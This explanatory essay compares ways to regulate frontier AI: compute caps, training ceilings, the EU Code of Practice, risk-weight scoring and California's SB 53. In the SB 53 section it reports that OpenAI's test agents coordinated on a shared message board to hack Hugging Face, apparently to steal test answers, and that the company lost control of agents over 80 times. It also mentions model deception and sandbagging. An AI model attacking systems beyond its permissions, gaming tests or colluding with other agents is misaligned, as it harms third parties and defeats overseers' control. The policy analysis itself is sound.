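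The longer version, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), explains the procedure. A company logs every job on its chips, recording who ran it, on what type of chip, for how long and with what data. It converts the hours into a common unit, since some chips do much more work per hour than others. People and AI systems then sort the jobs. Capabilities research includes experimenting on algorithms, preparing training data, training stronger models and using AI to help with any of these. Serving customers counts only if the company later trains on the results.

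The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as something else. An outside auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen suggest initially including it in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then moving it as soon as possible to a channel with heavier liability, such as financial reporting.

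In one illustration, a company that isn't pacing has 100,000 chips and uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research. A 15% cap would cut this by more than three quarters, from 66,000 chips to 15,000, and most of the rest could serve customers.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely fast AI-driven progress, by a year. They have little confidence in any single detail of the proposal. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up a more durable regime.

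In a separate estimate, Parrack suggests that 3.5 times as much compute might make research about 1.9 times as fast, because each additional parallel experiment helps less. If the same relation held in reverse, cutting capabilities compute from 66% to 15% would roughly halve the speed of research. A year of work would then take two, so a year's delay is plausible if about a year of work remains. The delay would be shorter if a company outside the cap took the lead.

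Like a leverage ratio, the cap sets a proportion rather than a fixed amount, so the delay also depends on how fast companies buy chips. A company whose total compute grew 4.4-fold would have as many chips on capabilities research as before the cap. Under a 15% cap, every extra chip for capabilities research would require almost six extra chips for other purposes.

The proposal depends on classifying jobs correctly, which requires some of the judgement that a crude limit is supposed to avoid. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) deliberately make the definition too broad, because they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI progress. If experts could not apply the definition consistently, Westover and Sheffield would drop some of the exemptions. In the extreme case, all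 of a company's work would count, which would end disputes over classification but also limit safety research.

One option proposed by Lifland and colleagues would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving no more than 5% for anything else. With limited exceptions, a company would have to publish all its code and results, so any advance in capabilities would go to its competitors as well. Auditors therefore wouldn't have to decide whether the safety research was really about safety. They would check that the company had published it, which is much easier.

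Auditing would still have to be unusually thorough. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a real slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to hide or relabel work. With extra measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, still far below the 66% in the illustration. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every other pacing proposal needs the same auditing, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Anthropic has already published a snapshot of its compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and plans to let outside evaluators verify it.

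A regulator could also impose a deployment lag, under which a company could use only models of at least a certain age, perhaps nine months, to help with AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate a cap on AI R&D compute as similarly good or slightly better than a lag. They would ideally combine the two, because the cap slows research immediately while the lag has longer-term benefits.

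An economic model in Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, casts some doubt on the need to cut capabilities research at all. Gan compared ways of finding extra compute for safety research. Taking it from customers early in the period of fastest progress lowered the modelled chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a more optimistic starting assumption. The best rule that also cut capabilities research lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage point. But the regulator in the model can delay each new capability only up to a deadline, so the results are of little use for judging a long halt. Gan also assumes that more safety compute produces useful safety knowledge, which people who want a cap to buy time would not take for granted.

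### A ceiling on training compute

The oldest kind of hard limit is a ban on training runs above a certain size. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how such a ban could work between countries, building on an earlier draft of an international agreement. Governments would prohibit training above a set number of operations and track the production of AI chips, so that new chips went only to monitored data centres. They would restrict research into better algorithms, which would otherwise let developers build stronger models under the same ceiling. They would also restrict research into spreading a training run across many sites, which would make the run harder to detect. Each government would let others verify that it was complying. If dangerous models already existed, inspectors would also have to monitor how people ran them.

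*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify a ceiling. The times below are for the 10,000-chip cluster from the earlier example.

| Ceiling | Number of proposals | Compared with the American trigger of 10²⁶ | Time for 10,000 chips to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 | A hundredth | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1 | A tenth | 29 days |
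| 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 | Ten times | 8 years |

The draft behind *The Closing Window* has the lowest ceiling. It would regulate training runs of 10²² FLOP or more. It would also limit further training of an existing model to 10²³ FLOP, which addresses gains after pretraining that a loss limit does not cover. The two proposals with the highest ceiling also limit the speed of a computing cluster. At the lower of their two speed limits, 10¹⁹ operations a second, a developer would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, which would give inspectors plenty of time to notice.

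These ceilings differ by a factor of 1,000. The lowest would forbid even new models much smaller than many already in use, while the highest would leave developers considerable room to continue. Once governments have agreed on a number, compliance is easy to check, but choosing the number requires judging how dangerous the next models are likely to be, which nobody can measure well.

A country that adopted a cap when others did not might fall behind. Parrack argues that the United States could do so without falling behind, because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China and could match Chinese research with a fraction of that compute. This argument supports a cap on the share of compute used for research more than it supports a very low training ceiling, which would forbid large runs however many chips a country had.

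### The objection that a cap stops safe work too

A hard limit treats careful and careless developers alike. If two companies reach a loss of 0.70, both have to stop, even if only one can monitor its model well. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. Under their ideal risk limit, a company would gain by switching to an algorithm that was ten times less efficient but safer. It could also build a stronger model whenever it had good evidence of safety, and that model might then help with safety research. A hard limit removes that option and gives companies much less reason to invest in safety.

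Supporters of hard limits argue that regulators may be unable to tell safe work from unsafe work. If so, an exemption for safe work would cover whatever companies describe as safe, and the companies with the most optimistic assessments would gain the most. Wrongly stopping a safe project delays or loses its benefits, whereas wrongly allowing a dangerous one could cause irreversible harm. The losses from stopping are also limited, because the compute cap lets companies go on serving customers and doing safety research.

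This is a good reply while measurement is as poor as supporters believe, but it weakens as evaluations improve. It also does not settle how a cap should end. Pachocki's limit would lift once people could understand and monitor models well enough, but someone would have to decide whether a new monitoring method met that standard, and companies waiting to train their next model would press for approval. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman, who prefers compute caps to loss limits, argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, or is likely to find out soon. A fixed end date would avoid the dispute over whether the standard had been met, but the cap might then expire before anyone had learned how to make the next models safe.

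## The case for detailed testing and risk-management rules

A hard limit on model size prohibits a developer from training larger models even if it has made its models much safer. Supporters of detailed rules would instead test each model, estimate its danger and require safeguards to match. They argue that danger depends on several factors, so a rule based on only one will often restrict the wrong models.

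A model that is very good at finding flaws in software may prevent more attacks than it causes if its developer offers it only to vetted security teams and monitors how they use it. If the developer publishes the weights instead, anyone can run the model, and a criminal can remove its safety training. The training compute and the underlying ability are the same in both cases, so even a perfect capability evaluation would miss most of the difference in risk. That difference comes from the safeguards, who has access and what they do with the model.

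Sixteen AI companies endorsed a version of this view at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Their joint commitments, quoted in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), let a company define intolerable risk by a model's capabilities, its safeguards and the setting in which people use it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats capability as an imperfect proxy for risk and training compute as a worse one, because compute is only a proxy for capability. It recommends against using compute to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

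Supporters also argue that detailed rules give developers a reason to invest in safety. Suppose a filter costing $50 million would block most attempts to get a model's help with a pathogen. Under a compute cap, the developer is allowed to train and release the same models with or without the filter. Under a rule that depends on the remaining risk, buying the filter could let it release a model months earlier. Risk weights give banks a similar incentive to reduce risk.

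### Hooker's argument against compute thresholds

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) made this case soon after President Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act had adopted compute thresholds. At the time, Sara Hooker headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI developer Cohere. Cohere condensed the essay for policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds*. Hooker's simplest example is two models trained with the same number of operations, only one of which has had safety training. A compute threshold treats them alike, although the one with safety training is much less dangerous.

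Much of the essay's evidence concerns small models overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard, the best scores of models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. The 8-billion-parameter version of Aya 23 easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they seem, because compute also depends on the amount of training text, and a small model trained on enough text can use as much compute as a large one. Hooker's list of techniques that add ability for few extra operations, such as using better data, training on a stronger model's outputs and letting a model reason step by step, is stronger evidence.

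Hooker also argued that nobody had justified the numbers in the thresholds. Researchers could predict roughly how pretraining loss would fall with more compute, but they were poor at predicting which abilities would appear. The executive order had a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One such model had already exceeded it sixfold but did not seem clearly more dangerous than its predecessors. Hooker recommended ranking models on an index of several measures and scrutinising the top 5% to 10%.

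The main argument has since become stronger. In September 2024, two months after the essay appeared, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI, a research group, found that a small amount of reasoning training had made OpenAI's o1 far better than GPT-4o at science and mathematics tests. Spending the same compute on more pretraining would have changed very little. On its index of general capability, the group found that the best models then improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The American state laws count reasoning training towards their threshold, but it uses so few operations that it barely changes the total.

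A developer can also improve a model after training, or build on somebody else's. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), enough inference compute could make a model below a threshold as powerful as models above it. But a model at the level of GPT-4 might not make good use of 100,000 times as much inference compute.

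Defenders of compute thresholds have responded by narrowing their claim, and none of the three sources discussed here would let compute alone decide whether a developer may release a model. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until government agencies can evaluate models well, and that a threshold that only requires developers to register does little harm. But it accepts that rules preventing deployment would need careful cost-benefit analysis. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* goes further and argues that deployment decisions should depend on evaluations of actual risk, with compute used only to choose which models to evaluate. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also accepts compute only as an initial filter.

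### One model's path through the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act gives little detail on how developers should evaluate their models and reduce systemic risks. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, supplies it. Independent experts led the drafting. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must comply with the act another way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered the chapter the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

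A company that has signed the Code and is training a model above the EU's compute threshold must approve a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. The framework describes the company's risk tiers, the safeguards each tier requires and when the company expects its models to exceed the highest tier they have reached. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy. During training, the company runs quick tests at checkpoints it chooses, which it may define by training compute.

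The company must complete a full assessment before release. It must consider four risks, however unlikely it thinks they are: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, but it decides how many to write and how detailed to make them.

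It then tests the model. For cyberattacks, testers must try at least as hard to bring out the dangerous ability as a relevant attacker would. They need tools like those the model's users will have, and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for designing and running most evaluations.

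The chapter also requires an adequate compute budget for testing but gives no figure. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report* examined 78 of AISI's own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, and found that AI agents needed more computation to solve longer tasks. A fixed budget therefore runs out on the longest tasks first, which can make a model look less capable than it is. Two companies could both follow the Code, choose different budgets and reach different conclusions about equally capable models.

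The company uses the tests and other evidence to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. The estimate can be a range of probabilities or a word such as "moderate". The company then compares the estimate with the tiers in its framework. These tiers must be measurable and refer to capabilities, and the model must not have reached at least one of them. The company must also leave a safety margin to allow for weak tests and safeguards that might fail. It chooses the tiers, the margin and the amount of risk it will accept, but must justify these choices. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

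The chapter lists eight kinds of safety measure, including filters on a model's inputs and outputs and access limited to vetted users. It doesn't require any particular one, but whatever the company chooses must withstand deliberate attempts to get around it. The security rules are much more specific. The company must plan for attackers roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and €1 million. It must encrypt stored weights and keep a register of every device that holds them, or achieve the same protection another way. These duties are close to a minimum standard, except that a model less capable than one already available for download is exempt.

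Independent evaluators must normally test the model too. The company can skip this if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if an early search finds nobody qualified, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty. After release, the company must give other outside evaluators free access, and it normally cannot hold back their findings for more than 30 business days. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of experts in which 62% to 87%, depending on the type of risk, agreed that outside audits before deployment would reduce the risk, and 98% thought such audits technically feasible. These are opinions rather than measurements of what audits achieve, but they cover one of the Code's most demanding requirements.

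By the time of release, the company must send the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change its mind. The report includes the relevant test results, at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from the outside evaluators. The company does not need the office's approval to release the model. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

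The company must usually update the report every six months if the model is among its most capable. It must also update the report if more inference compute, new tools or further training change the model enough to undermine the original justification. A training compute threshold would miss the first two changes.

### How much the Code leaves to developers

The Code sets the order of the work, the deadlines, the four risks developers must assess, and many of the security requirements. Developers decide how much risk is too much and have wide discretion over how to measure it.

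Some of this discretion is justified because a legally fixed list of tests would soon go out of date, whereas a duty to use state-of-the-art methods becomes stricter as methods improve. The Code also recognises new techniques that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently, so a developer can benefit from finding one. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the Code would make companies' practices safer by turning the act's general requirements into concrete standards. Daws's *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (2026) reported that OpenAI explained how its safety work lines up with the Code shortly before enforcement began. But an account of existing practice doesn't show that the Code changed it.

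When developers have discretion over how they test, regulators struggle to compare them. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risks, which makes it harder to determine whether a given developer has assessed the risk adequately. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, objects that the office has little power over the definitions it enforces. Technical results can hide judgements about what counts as safe or when to stop testing. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them.

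Even the Code's more specific provisions need interpretation. For example, the Code requires companies either to put risk monitoring under an executive who does not also run research or product development, or to divide responsibility in some other suitable way. Fifteen months after the Code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offered a legal analysis and a detailed checklist for dividing these responsibilities.

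Still, a developer's judgement is not final, because the AI Office can use its enforcement powers to check it. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk. If those developers' answers prove impossible to compare, the obvious remedy for supporters of detailed rules is to standardise the measurements, as bank supervisors did with risk weights.

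### Risk weights for AI models

The most literal version of risk weights for AI comes from Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*. The proposal covers models that developers use internally, where the most capable versions often appear first and the law applies least. It begins with a score called Effective Compute-at-Risk:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute. A is its autonomy, measured from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system in the industry so far. R is its reach, on a similar scale, and reflects how many users and other systems it could affect if it misbehaved. A higher score leads to stricter safeguards.

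Mehta's example is a research agent that about 400 of a company's own staff use. Its compute is 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It has many tools and can work on long tasks, but it cannot deploy code on its own, so its autonomy is 0.70. Its reach is 0.15, which is higher than its small number of users would suggest because production systems use code that it writes. The score is

3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵.

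This estimate would leave the model below the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10²⁵. But the company has disclosed only some of the model's access to tools, so Mehta gives ranges of 0.55 to 0.85 for autonomy and 0.10 to 0.25 for reach. The proposal uses the upper end of each range, which raises the score to 6.4 × 10²⁵ and puts the model in the strictest tier. A company that discloses more can narrow the ranges and may face lighter requirements.

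The table changes the judged factors one at a time and then together, with compute held constant.

| Autonomy | Reach | ECAR | Strictest tier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 1.65 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 0.70 | 0.15 | 3.15 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 0.70 | 0.25 | 5.25 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 0.85 | 0.25 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

Reach affects the result most. Raising it from 0.15 to 0.25 moves the model into the strictest tier, while raising autonomy to 1 would give only 4.5 × 10²⁵. Under Mehta's cautious rule, an assessor who set the upper limit for reach at 0.19 instead of 0.25 would get 4.8 × 10²⁵, which would keep the model out of the strictest tier. The evidence available today seems too weak to justify choosing 0.25 over 0.19.

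Two other measures reflect the company's safety work. One counts hours of adversarial testing, with more weight for testers who are independent or have deeper access. In the example, 1,680 hours count as only 588 because the company's own team did 1,200 of them, at a weight of 0.3. The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours. The company could make up the difference with about 1,370 more hours from its own team or about 840 from the outside contractors, so it has a reason to hire outsiders. The other measure is how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. The model scores 0.62 and needs 0.75.

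Given these results, the company would have to limit the model's network access and stop it from contributing code to production systems until an independent audit. It could not give the model more users or tools, and it would have to arrange further independent testing.

One weakness is that the scales are relative to the rest of the industry, so a model's score can fall when another company builds a more autonomous model. If the industry's highest level of autonomy doubled, this model's autonomy rating would fall from 0.70 to 0.35 and its score would halve, although it would be just as dangerous as before. Mehta thinks it is appropriate for the scale to move with the industry, and would tighten requirements when capabilities across the industry rise quickly. That could offset the problem, but only if the adjustment were large enough.

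Critics may object that nobody can calibrate these weights. Mehta replies that ECAR is an estimate, like banks' risk-weighted assets, and that regulators have found those useful despite their flaws. With a formula, a company has to state its assumptions and link them to particular safeguards, which gives outsiders something to review. Mehta also suggests standard tables for assigning the factors, so that any trained assessor would give the same model the same score.

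This reply is only partly convincing. Standard tables would make assessors agree, but possibly on the wrong number, and AI has no record of outcomes, like loan defaults, to expose the error. Mehta acknowledges that the method could give false assurance and proposes to test it in simulated emergencies. But those exercises would mainly measure how quickly and how well people respond, not whether a model with twice the score is twice as dangerous.

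But a compute threshold does not avoid the problem, because it in effect sets autonomy and reach to 1 for every model. Mehta's research agent would score 3 × 10²⁶ whether it was an internal tool or a product open to the whole world. Even a poor estimate of reach would distinguish between those two cases.

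## The case for making developers publish and follow their own safety plans

Someone has to choose the weights in Mehta's formula and the limit in a compute cap. Supporters of a third approach think regulators don't yet know enough to choose either. They favour publish-and-follow laws, such as California's SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, which require developers to publish their own safety frameworks and penalise those that don't follow them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks, even though the US federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

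The nearest equivalent in finance is principles-based regulation. The regulator names an outcome, such as treating customers fairly, and each firm works out how to achieve it. A mortgage lender and an insurer can use different methods, and either can switch to a better one without waiting for a new rule.

Like principles-based regulation, SB 53 lets developers choose their own methods, but it demands less of them. A principles-based regulator can penalise a firm whose method fails to achieve the required outcome, whereas a developer that faithfully follows a poor framework has complied with SB 53. New York's abandoned ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk was closer to a principle in the sense used in financial regulation.

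### From framework to penalty under SB 53

Suppose a large developer's framework promises that an outside team will test any model that can find serious software flaws. When the developer releases such a model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises the risk assessments it made under the framework, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. If the report mentions no outside team, anyone who compares it with the framework can see that the developer may have broken its promise.

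The act lets a developer weaken its framework, but the developer must publish a justification with the new version. According to the National Law Review, it must review the framework at least once a year and update it within 30 days of any material change. A developer could relax a rule on 1 March, release a model on 10 March and tell the public about the change at the end of the month. It could then argue that it had followed the framework in force on the day of release.

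Some of what the developer produces goes only to the state.

| What the developer produces | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Before the duties below can work, with a yearly review | The public |
| Transparency report | With each new model | The public |
| Summary of risk assessments for models it uses internally | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
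| Critical safety incident report | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | The Office of Emergency Services, which publishes anonymised totals |

The schedule for internal models comes from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill.

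Staff are another source of information. ZwillGen, a law firm, explains that a developer may not stop a "covered employee" from disclosing a danger to public health or safety, or a violation of the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, and a whistleblower who wins in court can recover legal fees. But covered employees are only those whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who noticed a broken promise would not have these particular protections.

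Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer owes a penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so even a clearly broken promise has no legal force under this clause if the Attorney General chooses not to enforce it.

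### The argument that disclosure produces evidence

Much of the reasoning behind SB 53 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025). Governor Newsom commissioned it from scholars at Stanford, UC Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. The report took no position on any bill, but Senator Scott Wiener announced in July 2025, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that SB 53 would now build on its recommendations.

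The argument begins with how little legislators know. The science of AI evaluation is immature, experts disagree about how likely severe harm is, and developers disclose little about their security practices or pre-release testing. Legislators could therefore easily write the wrong detailed rule, and early choices about a technology are hard to reverse. But waiting for harm is also dangerous, since some of it may be irreversible.

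Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend policies that generate evidence. Developers know the most about their own models, so they should publish information about risks and safeguards, following clear standards that policymakers set. Outside evaluators, whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents would help others check that information. The report calls this "trust but verify". Brookings similarly describes SB 53 as a way to build the evidence for future regulation without freezing the technology.

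By November 2026 the law had been in force for most of a year, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie report on implementing it, defended the approach again. It presents SB 53 as an answer to the dilemma that rules made too early may entrench bad policy, while rules made too late may leave people exposed to serious risks. It says the law isn't sufficient, because California still needs better capacity to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. Scott Singer, a lead writer of both reports, helped to develop the approach, so the second report offers little independent confirmation.

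The argument is good in principle. If developers publish their capability thresholds and test results for several years, legislators may be able to see which tests gave useful warnings and require everyone to use them. But catastrophes are rare, so most of the evidence would have to come from near misses. Incident reports are therefore the most important part of the system, and they are also the part where SB 53 has performed worst.

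### The incident that SB 53 did not capture

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a cybersecurity test, apparently to steal the answers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing.

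An official at the Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI explains that this reading is plausible because three of the act's four categories of critical safety incident did not apply. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer. The institute thought the attack might meet some of that category's conditions, but it was much less clear whether it met all of them.

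Part of the cause is a late change to the bill. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an amendment narrowed certain categories of incident to those that result in harm. This excluded near misses in those categories, which removed much of the evidence the law was supposed to collect.

The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators, and the state learned more by investigating. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, says the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes this account, and its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively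 with the Attorney General's office.

The confidential summaries may contain better evidence, but outsiders can't judge that yet. The first annual reports from the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General are due from January 2027. According to CounselStack's text of the act, the office must leave out of its reports anything that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

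### Complaints that OpenAI broke its own framework

Developers were writing safety frameworks well before any law required them. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that three companies' policies included conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. SB 53 made such promises enforceable from January 2026. The clearest test of that change so far involves OpenAI.

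The first complaint came within six weeks. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and rated its cybersecurity risk "high" under the company's Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused the company of breaking that framework. The watchdog argued that a high rating required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have added them.

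OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", though a lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group, disagreed. It also acknowledged having no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relying on substitute tests. OpenAI had therefore written the promise, interpreted it and chosen the tests that determined whether it applied. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

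In May OpenAI published a new document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet the law's requirements. In it, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each tier had its own safeguards. The promise is fairly specific, and it is easy to check whether OpenAI has assigned the tiers.

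Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that by September OpenAI had assigned no tiers to the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and that the Midas Project now alleged at least three violations of SB 53. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and that the newer document explained how its existing practices matched legal requirements.

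That defence is hard to reconcile with the text as Forlini describes it, because a promise to assign tiers does more than explain existing practice. If a court agreed with the watchdog and counted each release as one violation, the maximum fine would be $3 million. The harm to safety is less clear, because OpenAI may have used suitable safeguards without publishing the tiers. But readers could not tell which of the promised safeguards applied.

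California appears not to have fined any developer under SB 53. Its November lawsuit against OpenAI comes closest. It alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. But the front page of the complaint cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. OpenAI may also have more to lose under these older laws than from SB 53's fines. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the Attorney General wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the allegedly risky ones. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

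### Whether developers will promise less

A company that can be fined for breaking its promises has a reason to promise less. OpenAI could have avoided the September complaint by promising to "assess relevant risks as appropriate", because no watchdog could have shown that it broke that promise. SB 53 requires a framework to cover ten subjects, so a company can't leave one out, but it can write about each in general terms.

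At present the fines are probably too small to have much effect on how developers word their plans. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that it will break a promise and the state will prove it. With a maximum fine of $1 million, the promise has an expected cost of at most $100,000. If the maximum were $1 billion, the expected cost could reach $100 million, and the company's lawyers would try to delete the promise or surround it with exceptions. Larger fines would give developers more reason both to keep their promises and to make them vague.

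Supporters reply that a vague plan still hurts a developer once it is published, because rivals, staff and the public can all see that it is weak. There is some evidence for this in the case of the public. The Midas Project needed only the framework and the documents OpenAI published with its models to make both complaints, and both became national news. Still, neither led to a known fine, and a watchdog can much more easily embarrass a company for breaking a specific promise than for never making one.

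Staff could expose more, since they know what a vague phrase means in practice. However, the legislature removed contractors from the act's whistleblower protections before passing it, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's weakening to industry lobbying.

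Competition may strengthen or weaken safety plans. A developer with a strong framework can advertise it, but a competitor's weaker framework gives it an excuse to relax its own. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades nine leading AI companies, recently warned that many of them were quietly retreating from safety commitments. Supporters of publication would hope for the opposite, though the warning comes from an organisation that campaigns for stricter rules.

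Frameworks can still influence what a company does. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced that its forthcoming Astra model had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks. It paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026). The company also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Both steps followed a public failure, so they are weak evidence that publishing a framework alone would have been enough.

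Britain's experience before the financial crisis suggests that principles need close supervision. The Financial Services Authority, then the country's main financial regulator, relied heavily on broad principles, including a duty to keep adequate financial resources. Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that depended on short-term borrowing from investors, suffered a run in September 2007, and the government nationalised it five months later. The regulator's own review in 2008 found that supervisors had allowed three years between full assessments of the bank and had not given it a programme for reducing its risks. Northern Rock also had to meet detailed capital rules, so principles may not have caused its failure. But the authority could at least inspect the bank and demand changes. California has less power over a developer's framework and no equivalent of a bank supervisor who visits regularly.

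A legislature could reduce the incentive to be vague by requiring certain promises, such as a measurable threshold for each major risk. *Trust but Verify* treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the main choices California still has to make. The more detail the state requires, the closer its law comes to the EU's approach. Some of the detail in OpenAI's framework may already come from EU rules. Its four categories match the four risks that developers must assess under the EU Code of Practice, which also requires risk tiers. If OpenAI wrote the framework partly to satisfy the EU, then California might now enforce a specific promise that OpenAI made because of European rules.

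## The case for a simple threshold beneath detailed rules

A legislature can combine a crude number with detailed tests, as bank supervisors did when Basel III added a leverage ratio as a backstop to the risk-weighted rules. Most defenders of compute thresholds want some such combination. But unlike the leverage ratio, their threshold usually selects which models to examine, and almost everything else depends on the examination. This avoids a great deal of testing, but it gives little protection when the examination is wrong.

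### Compute as a first filter

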